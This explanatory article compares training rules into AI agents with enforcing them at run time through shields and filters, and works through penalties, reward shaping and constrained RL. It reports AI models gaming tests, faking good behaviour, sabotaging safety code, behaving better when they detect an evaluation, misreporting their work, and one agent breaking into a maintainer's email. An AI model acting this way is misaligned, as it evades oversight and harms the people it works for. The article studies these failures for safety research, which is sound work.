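# Should an AI agent's rules be trained in or enforced at run time?

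## Training a rule in and enforcing it at run time

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action, such as a drone that resets its acceleration ten times a second or a language model that searches files and sends emails for its user. Developers usually want an agent to keep certain rules, such as staying clear of walls or keeping customer data inside the company. They can train the agent until it tends to comply, or they can build a separate mechanism that stops violations while the agent runs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a research workshop, describes this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Many real systems do both, and the two interact. A blocking mechanism can change what an agent learns, and what the agent has learned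 affects how often the mechanism has to intervene.

### How an agent learns

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error guided by a numerical score. For example, a robot that delivers parcels is at each step in some *state*, here its square on a map, and takes an *action*, here a move to a neighbouring square. The environment then produces a new state and a *reward*, a number the designers chose to measure success. This robot gets 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for every step.

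The robot's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Its *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow from a given moment:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In the robot example γ is 1, so the return is a plain sum of the rewards. Together, the states, actions, rewards and responses form a Markov decision process.

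During training, the agent acts with its current policy while the training program records what happens. An algorithm then adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. The agent acts again with the changed policy, and the cycle repeats for thousands or millions of rounds. To learn this way, the agent must sometimes try actions whose results are unknown, which makes training itself risky. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article on run-time blocking, attributes unsafe behaviour during learning partly to this need to explore. Some agents learn by imitation instead, with an algorithm that fits the policy to an expert's recorded actions and uses no reward.

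Two routes lead to the robot's customer. The short one takes 4 steps and crosses a lawn that the robot must not enter, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. The road takes 8 steps, for a return of 10 − 8 = 2. The reward includes no penalty for entering the lawn, so successful training produces a robot that drives across it.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the text gives the new state. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, when the model receives a single score. That score might depend on whether a maths answer is correct, or it might come from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. The policy is the language model itself. It already computes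 a probability for each of the 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so training only has to shift those probabilities.

Single tokens are an awkward unit of action for an agent that uses tools, so *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole tool call, such as one database query, as one action, and the full sequence of earlier observations and actions as the state. Whole tool calls are also a suitable unit for rules, because a ban on emailing a file applies to the call that sends it rather than to any particular token in that call.

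### What counts as a rule

A rule here is a set of forbidden actions or outcomes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) defines a rule for actions using a function L(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it is not. The rule forbids every pair for which L is 0. For the robot, those pairs are the moves that would put it on the grass. The rule is separate from the reward, so the designers can raise the delivery fee without changing the list of forbidden moves.

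Forbidden outcomes take more work to enforce than forbidden actions. To turn a forbidden outcome into a list of forbidden actions, somebody has to know how the environment will respond several steps ahead. A drone that flies too fast towards a wall, for example, may be unable to stop, in which case the action that caused the crash came well before the contact. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster, so the mistake is entering the chain at all.

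With language-model agents, the difficulty often lies in combinations of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data, and a check that looks only at the email will miss the leak. The definition above still covers this case if the state includes the agent's history. The rule then forbids sending the email in any state where the agent has already read the confidential records.

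An agent follows a *trained-in rule* because training changed its policy, with nothing outside the policy blocking violations. The simplest way to train in a rule is to penalize violations, for example by giving a robot a negative reward each time it enters a lawn it should stay off. *Run-time enforcement* uses a mechanism outside the policy to block, replace or stop forbidden actions while the agent runs. Action masks remove forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses, while shields and safety filters block or replace unsafe choices. Guards check a language model's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls.

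Writing a rule in a model's prompt neither trains it in nor enforces it at run time. If a developer writes "never send customer data without approval" in the prompt, the model becomes less likely to do so. But as Kaptein and colleagues point out, nothing prevents the email from being sent if the model calls the email tool anyway. The instruction works only as well as the model has been trained to follow instructions.

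### Four combinations

A mechanism that blocks actions at run time can also block them during training, and developers can switch it on or off at either stage. Experiments that test all four combinations are the most informative.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with a simulated drone in narrow mazes. The drone learned by imitating an expert controller, and a filter corrected any proposed acceleration that fell outside a safe set. The researchers trained one policy with the filter and one without it, then flew each policy 108 times with the filter and 108 times without it. The last column below gives the results for the smallest training set, 10,000 examples. Flights that neither arrived nor hit a wall ran out of time.

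| Mechanism in training | Mechanism at deployment | What the combination can reveal | Drone: arrivals / wall contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | How the agent behaves if nobody imposes the rule | 90 / 0 |
| On | On | How well the agent works with a mechanism it has trained with | 102 / 0 |
| On | Off | Whether the agent internalised the rule | 78 / 6 |
| Off | On | What late enforcement costs | 60 / 0 |

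An agent has *internalised* a rule if it keeps following the rule after the mechanism that enforced it is removed. The term describes only behaviour, so a robot that stays on the road after the barrier round the lawn is removed has internalised the rule, whatever its network represents about lawns. The natural comparison is with an agent that never had the mechanism, and the drone did badly by that standard. The policy trained with the filter hit walls six times when run without it, while the policy that never had a filter hit none.

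Researchers disagree about whether a shield can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows that it may be removed once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, hold that the shield has to stay, because the safety guarantee applies only to the corrected action and not to the underlying policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against removing the shield suddenly, because the agent relies too heavily on it, and proposes phasing it out instead.

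The disagreement depends on what the agent experiences while the mechanism is on. Suppose a filter silently replaces every move towards the lawn with a move along the road. The robot then gets the same return whether it proposes the lawn or the road, so training may never remove the forbidden proposal. A penalty instead lets the robot enter the lawn and lowers its return for doing so. But a deployed agent normally receives no rewards, so penalties end with training, and a rule that relies on a penalty alone always faces the "on then off" test.

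"Off then on" represents a developer who wants to add a rule to a finished agent. The robot heads for the lawn as it always has, and a filter blocks it at the edge. It may find a way round, or it may keep trying the same move and lose a point each time. Earlier work on control systems, cited in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), found that a policy that doesn't take its filter into account can attempt unsafe actions repeatedly. An experiment that counted only violations would give this robot a perfect score, so the number of completed tasks matters as much.

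The harm from enforcing a rule *late* is easy to overstate, because some of the lost return comes from the rule itself. Closing the lawn lowers the robot's best possible return from 6 to 2 however early it learns of the closure, so only a shortfall below 2 is due to the timing. An agent with late enforcement should therefore be compared with one that had the mechanism in both stages. By that comparison, late enforcement does the drone serious harm, with 60 arrivals instead of 102.

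The drone figures are weak evidence, though. All six wall contacts happened at a single bend, with one of the three random starting points for training. With more training data, adding the filter after training was no longer a disadvantage. It gave 102 arrivals both with 20,000 examples and with the full dataset, compared with 90 and 96 for the policy trained with the filter.

If the enforcement mechanism is on during both training and run time, the agent can adapt to it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robot policies, describes a policy that experiences the effects of its filter's interventions during training and learns to avoid needless overrides. This combination may well perform best, but it cannot show whether the agent would follow the rule without the filter, because the filter would catch any lapse.

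"Pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" mean different things in different papers. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), pre-shielding means applying a shield from the start of learning, and post-shielding means adding one at deployment. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and a post-shield overwrites the agent's choice.

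### The case for each side

The argument for training a rule in is that the finished agent needs no monitor and can plan around the rule from the start. Cao and Borrelli's racing controller, for example, is a trained network that runs without a filter. A robot trained to avoid the lawn takes the road from its first step, whereas a filter that checks one move at a time acts only when the robot reaches the grass. Cao and Borrelli argue that if a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, the filter intervenes often or strongly, and the agent can end up behaving very differently from how its designers intended. However, training only gives the agent a tendency to follow the rule. Marra and colleagues object that rewards and penalties permit trade-offs and don't guarantee compliance on inputs the agent hasn't encountered.

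The argument for enforcement is that people can inspect the rule, change it and sometimes prove that it holds. Anyone can read an enforced list of forbidden squares, which nobody could do if the list were encoded in a network's weights. People can also change the rule without retraining. In *AnySafe* (2025), an operator shows a robot's filter an image of an undesirable outcome, and the filter adapts to prevent it. Proving that a rule holds requires a formal model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how a program can use such a model to compute every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the agent within those states. The proof applies to the real environment only as far as the model matches it. For example, a shield that is guaranteed to keep a drone out of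 any state marked "collision" cannot guarantee that the drone's vision system recognised the building.

### Reward hacking and distribution shift

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, describes a hypothetical household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. It could score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. Reward hacking can also undermine a trained-in rule. If a penalty depends on a sensor in the lawn, a path the sensor misses incurs no penalty, and training will favour that path just as it would a permitted short cut.

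*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent saw in training and those it meets in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) separate five things that can change in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. The delivery robot might start from a new depot, see through a dirty camera, run a cut-down copy of its policy on a cheaper computer, skid on an icy road, or work for a different fee. They argue that robustness to one of these changes is not evidence of robustness to another. A shift can undermine a trained-in rule by taking the agent into states its training didn't prepare it for, and it can undermine an enforced rule by making the enforcement mechanism's model of the world false.

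Switching a mechanism on or off between training and deployment is also a shift of this kind, because it changes the environment the policy acts in without changing the policy. A command to drive on to the lawn leaves the robot on the road while the filter is on, but puts it on the grass when the filter is off.

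## Penalising violations in the reward, and how agents get round the penalty

The delivery robot crosses the lawn because crossing returns 6 and the road returns 2. A penalty lowers the reward whenever the robot breaks the rule:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)

The penalised reward is r′ = r − λc(s, a), where r is the original reward and the violation signal c(s, a) equals 1 if action a breaks the rule in state s and 0 otherwise. The designers choose λ (lambda), the size of the penalty. The training algorithm then maximises the return from r′ just as it would have maximised the return from r.

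### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose we subtract a penalty λ from the robot's reward once per crossing, on the move that takes it on to the grass. Crossing now returns 6 − λ and the road still returns 2, so the road is the better choice only when λ exceeds 4. At λ = 3, a well-trained robot still crosses the grass and gets 3 instead of 6.

That threshold of 4 is the value of the four steps that the short cut saves, and doesn't depend on how much anyone minds about the lawn. For a customer whose road route is 12 steps longer than the lawn route, a penalty of 5 is far too small. If the designers double the amount they deduct for each step to make the robot hurry, they also double the threshold, perhaps without noticing. A well-trained agent breaks the rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

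The penalty also depends on detecting the violation. Suppose a sensor in the lawn registers a crossing with probability q, and the robot loses λ only when it does. Training favours the behaviour with the highest average return, and crossing now returns 6 − qλ on average, so the condition becomes qλ > 4. A penalty of 5 works only if q exceeds 0.8. If the sensor registers half of all crossings, λ must exceed 8, and if it registers a tenth, λ must exceed 40.

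An enormous penalty, set to make up for a poor sensor, can produce an agent that attempts nothing. Suppose the robot can decline a delivery for a return of 0, the road runs beside the lawn so that its wheels slip on to the grass on 5% of road trips, and the sensor now registers every violation. The road then returns 2 − 0.05λ on average, which falls below 0 once λ exceeds 40. A robot trained with λ = 50 therefore does best by refusing every job, and so never breaks the rule.

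In this example, any λ between about 4.2 and 40 gives the behaviour the designers want. A more slippery road narrows the range, which disappears if the robot slips on more than a third of its trips. The robot then crosses the lawn if the penalty is small and stays at the depot if it is large.

A heavy penalty can also stop the robot learning a worthwhile route. If we ignore slipping and assume that half of an untrained robot's deliveries cross the lawn while the other half keep to the road, the average attempt returns 4 − λ/2. With λ = 5 that is 1.5, which is better than declining, so the robot keeps trying and can learn that the road is better. With λ = 50 it is −21, and the robot may learn to decline every delivery before it can tell the two routes apart. Some methods adjust λ automatically during training so that designers don't have to guess it, while an action mask doesn't need a penalty.

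### Extra rewards that cannot impose a rule

Penalties are one kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to steer what an agent learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged, meaning the policy with the highest expected return. Their method assigns every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and rewards each move from state s to state s′ by the change in potential:

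F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, γ is 1. If the potential of each road square is minus the number of steps left to the customer's door, the depot has a potential of −8 and the door has 0. Each move along the road towards the door then earns an immediate bonus of 1, whereas before the robot had to wait eight steps for any sign that it was on the right track. More frequent feedback can speed up learning considerably.

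The bonuses cannot change which route is best. Over a whole journey, the robot gains each square's potential on arriving there and loses it again on leaving, so everything in between cancels:

sum of discounted bonuses = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of steps. If the last state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(first state) remains, and that is the same whatever the agent did. The robot gets 8 extra points by either route. The lawn returns 14, the road returns 10, and the robot crosses the lawn.

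Giving the grass a very low potential, such as −100, does not help either, because the robot loses roughly 100 points when it moves onto the grass and regains them when it leaves.

Wiewiora gives another explanation in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action. Wiewiora proves that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the learner corrects through experience if it is wrong.

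*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designers know more about the environment. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.) The guarantee therefore can't help enforce a rule that the optimal policy would break. To keep the robot off the grass, the designers need a penalty that changes the optimal policy, and they then have no guarantee that the policy won't change in other ways too.

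Additions to the reward can easily cause unwanted changes in behaviour. Suppose the designers give the robot 3 points for every step towards the customer and deduct nothing extra for steps away. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back gains 3 − 2 = 1 point per round trip, for ever, and never delivers the parcel. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to additions that do not come from a potential. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a famous later case of a badly chosen reward. An agent steering a boat was supposed to win a race, but it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more points.

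### Reward hacking in language models

The boat is a case of reward hacking, and language models now do something similar when they write software. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual training set-up. Developers give the model a snapshot of a real software project from before somebody fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug, and reward it if its repair passes hidden tests. They want a correct repair, but the model can also earn the reward by tampering with the tests, by writing code that recognises the test inputs, or by making the program stop early and report success.

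*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of cheating can be more than a nuisance and can cause much worse problems beyond programming. The study came largely from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers began with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. They told it about some ways of cheating on programming tests, either through further training on invented documents or through the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs, selecting tasks on which the cheats would work.

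The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its scores on tests of other kinds of misconduct worsened at about the point in training when cheating rose sharply, although no task had rewarded that other misconduct. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, it planned in half of its responses to appear better behaved than it was. It also cooperated with fictional criminals. As a coding agent working on safety research, including the code for this study, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. When it was asked to help build a detector for reward hacking, the resulting detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a comparison model that had not learned to cheat.

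The researchers then tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, using ordinary chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through many steps. The model had learned a rule that applied mainly to conversations. A developer who tested it only by chatting with it would have concluded that the repair had worked.

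Three other measures did work. The researchers could prevent the cheating, make the safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disregard what people want, while a model that has permission learns only to cheat.

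This result complicates the case for penalties, because how training describes an act seems to matter as well as whether the act is rewarded. But inoculation did not stop the cheating itself, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues also supplied the cheats and chose tasks on which they could work, so their experiment is good evidence of what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but poor evidence of how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

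### Whether models learn to please the grader

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, gave a more general version of the worry in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton drew the same distinction between producing answers that people like and pursuing the goals people intended.

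Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. We cannot tell from a single incident whether reward-driven training was the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses an incident that the institute reported on August 4, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet while running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The company blames its own operational security, motivated reasoning by its models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

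Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested more directly whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect with ordinary tests. If the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model tells the truth, and so does a model that would be honest regardless of the reward.

To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If only the promise affected the model's behaviour, the documents about the grader should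 have made little difference.

A late checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, compared with 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader as reinforcement learning went on. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

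A model that follows a trained-in rule to satisfy a grader may follow it perfectly while it believes it is being scored, but has no particular reason to follow it afterwards. The robot analogy doesn't cover this case, because the robot has no beliefs about sensors.

These o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and users never interacted with them. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was a project for a short course, but its result is enough to rule out the claim that every model trained on test results learns to optimise for the grader.

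Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, as Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of a reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, if it considers rigging a test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes honest code instead. A penalty would appear to have worked in that case, but it might not work when the model expects no grader.

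### How often current models cheat

The latest reward-hacking rates vary so much between models that an average would be meaningless. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

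With roughly 125 runs per model, 0.8% is about one run, so the order of the leading models means little. The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan's definition covers more than rigged tests. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB item that another team was using.

Gui measured a narrower behaviour on harder problems. Eight models, all from Chinese developers, attempted 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The models were supposed to work out each repair from the code in front of them, and Gui counted their attempts to find the finished repair instead, in later versions of the project or elsewhere on the machine. The finished repair was not available, because the test environment had no network connection and contained no later versions.

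Models looked anyway on 18 of the 20 tasks. The exceptions were simple jobs, such as correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice. Models typically began honestly and started searching when they got stuck, and more of them tended to do so on tasks at the edge of their ability. A cheating rate measured on easy work may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on difficult work. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, was flagged only once, for looking at installed software during a task where that was reasonable.

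Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut that models learned in training environments that actually leaked the answer. If so, the habit has persisted without the reward that created it, as designers hope a good rule will. The interpretation is plausible, but the study examined finished models and did not observe their training.

A third set of figures suggests caution about the low rates. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude models in environments with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, compared with 4.1% for each in Gray Swan's test. In one environment, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version,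 Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

This was a couple of days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model might also reasonably treat that line as an instruction to behave. But a detail from the same tests is harder to dismiss. peralice at first thought some of the grader's accusations were mistaken, because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded so honest. On closer inspection, the model had misreported numbers in its code in ways that mattered, so a human who trusted its account would have recorded a lower rate of cheating.

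### The detection gap

A penalty applies only to violations that somebody detects. The detection gap is the difference between the violations that occur and those that are detected. The earlier calculation treated q as a single number, as if the sensor were equally likely to miss any crossing, but real detectors are more likely to miss some crossings than others.

Suppose the sensor registers 90% of crossings through the middle of the lawn but none along the hedge, where the robot can cross in 6 steps. The designers set λ = 5 and believe this is enough, because the expected penalty for crossing the middle is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is above 4.

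| Route | Steps | Chance of detection | Return, λ = 0 | Return, λ = 5 | Return, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lawn | 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 1.5 | −39 |
| Along the hedge | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Road | 8 | none needed | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The penalty stops the robot from crossing the middle of the lawn, but the robot now crosses along the hedge instead. The sensor doesn't record these crossings, so no value of λ will move the robot to the road. The sensor's log has gone from a violation on nearly every trip to none, which is what the designers would have seen if the penalty had worked.

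More generally, penalising visible signs of misconduct can remove the signs and leave the misconduct. Because of this risk, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative to penalties in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. A monitor still checks for cheating during training. When it flags an attempt, the training program confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete when training ends. This can prevent cheating, including kinds that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learns the intended task. So far they have tried the method only with small models and simple monitors.

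### Keeping some checks out of training

Suppose the designers also have a camera that sees the whole lawn despite the hedge. They can connect it to the penalty or, as a precaution, leave it out of training and use it only to inspect the finished robot.

In a hypothetical 100 training runs with only the lawn sensor, 60 robots never discover the hedge and take the road, while the other 40 take the hedge. The sensor passes all 100, so a pass is no evidence that a robot keeps the rule. A camera that catches nine in ten hedge-crossers fails 36 of the 40 and passes 64 robots, 60 of which keep the rule. The camera is informative because nothing in training favoured robots that it would miss.

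The argument for keeping some checks out of training also applies to language models. Once a check contributes to the reward, a model can satisfy it either by behaving well or by behaving badly in a way the check misses, and developers can no longer tell from the score which it did. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that reward-seeking models may do well on alignment tests precisely because they try to do what the grader will judge favourably.

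Developers who keep a check out of training give up whatever it could have taught the model. They also have to avoid using the check to choose between versions of the model. A team that tries 20 versions and releases the one that passes has selected for passing, even though the check never entered the reward. And a model that recognises a test can behave well on it without having trained on it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. A check therefore has to stay out of training and also resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model doesn't treat it as a test.

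The obvious reply is that the designers should connect the camera. With λ = 5 and a 90% chance of detection, crossing by the hedge would have an expected return of 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which is lower than the road's. On this view, reward hacking is a fault in particular graders, and developers should fix them and train on a wider range of situations.

There is good evidence that this helps. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately, and both failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to fool, and included harmless models so that the auditor could not score well by always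 raising the alarm. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that more varied safety training worked where chat-style training had not. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are at least consistent with these results, although nobody outside the companies can say which change in training produced them.

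The reply is right about faults that developers know of, but it is much weaker against a model that already guesses correctly what each grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model earns full reward in every new training situation, so adding situations gives the algorithm nothing to correct. Christiano seems to take an intermediate position. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

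Developers can improve the checks they train on and still hold others back for testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents could see their scores on some safety benchmarks and worked to raise them. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. The improvements carried over to both, which is much better evidence that the methods work than higher scores on the benchmarks the agents could see.

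## Training under a limit on violations

Designers who use a penalty have to guess its size, and they learn only after training how many violations it prevents. In constrained training, they choose how many violations they will accept and the algorithm works out the penalty. The formal setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost signal and a limit d to the ordinary kind:

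maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. If each lawn crossing costs 1 and d is 0.1, the delivery robot may cross a lawn once every ten trips on average.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed a limit on violations as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents, mainly because a limit states the requirement directly, whereas nobody can tell before training which penalty corresponds to it. They also point out that once violations are rare enough, reducing them further usually makes no useful difference, which a limit can express but a penalty can't.

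### A penalty that tunes itself

The most common method combines the return and the limit in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training then alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy for the current λ, just as if λ were a fixed penalty. The second compares the policy's cost with the limit and adjusts λ, now called the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

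The step size η (eta) is a small positive number. The penalty rises when the robot breaks the rule more often than the limit allows and falls when it breaks the rule less often. It never falls below 0, because a negative penalty would reward violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

Suppose the robot crosses the lawn on a share p of its trips. Crossing returns 6 and the road returns 2, so the average return is 2 + 4p. With d = 0.1, the best permitted policy crosses on 10% of trips and earns 2.4. The Lagrangian is

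2 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1) = 2 + 0.1λ + (4 − λ)p

If λ is below 4, the robot does best by always crossing, and the violations push λ up. If λ is above 4, it does best by never crossing, and λ drifts down. So λ can settle only at 4, the threshold the designers had to calculate themselves when they used a fixed penalty. For a customer whose short cut saves 12 steps, λ would rise to 12 without anyone calculating it.

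At λ = 4, however, every value of p gives the same penalised reward, so maximising that reward doesn't keep the robot at 10%. Suppose the algorithm finds the best policy for the current λ before each update, with η = 1 and λ starting at 0. The robot crosses on every trip while λ rises by 0.9 per round. At 4.5 it switches to the road, and λ then falls by 0.1 per round. At 3.9 the robot goes back to crossing on every trip, λ jumps to 4.8, and the pattern repeats every ten rounds. Over the ten rounds the robot crosses on exactly 10% of trips, but a developer who stops training at any one round gets a robot that either always crosses or never does. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, which makes the swings smaller but may not remove them.

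### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, at least approximately, and not just the last one. Their algorithm, CPO, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate from the records how small changes to the network's weights would alter the return and the cost.
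3. Among policies close to the current one, pick the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit.
4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the return and take the step that reduces the cost fastest.
5. Check the proposed step against the recorded data, and shrink it if the estimated cost is still too high.

The search stays close to the current policy because records of one policy's behaviour are a poor guide to a very different policy. Suppose the robot crosses on half of its trips and each step can change that share by at most 10 percentage points. CPO lowers the share to 40%, 30%, 20% and then 10%, and stops there because any further gain in return would break the limit. It calculates a new multiplier at each step, so penalties from earlier steps don't push the share below 10%.

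Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a step can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one step, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest expected effect on later costs, in any state, of taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the policy may exceed the limit by up to about 1,400ε, which is 1.4 violations even when ε is only 0.001. This guarantee is weak, and it applies to an exact update that the practical algorithm only approximates.

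The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while training with the plain multiplier usually met the limit by the end but not throughout. A four-legged robot trained with the multiplier stayed roughly within the limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty of 1 led to massive violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

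### Damping the swings

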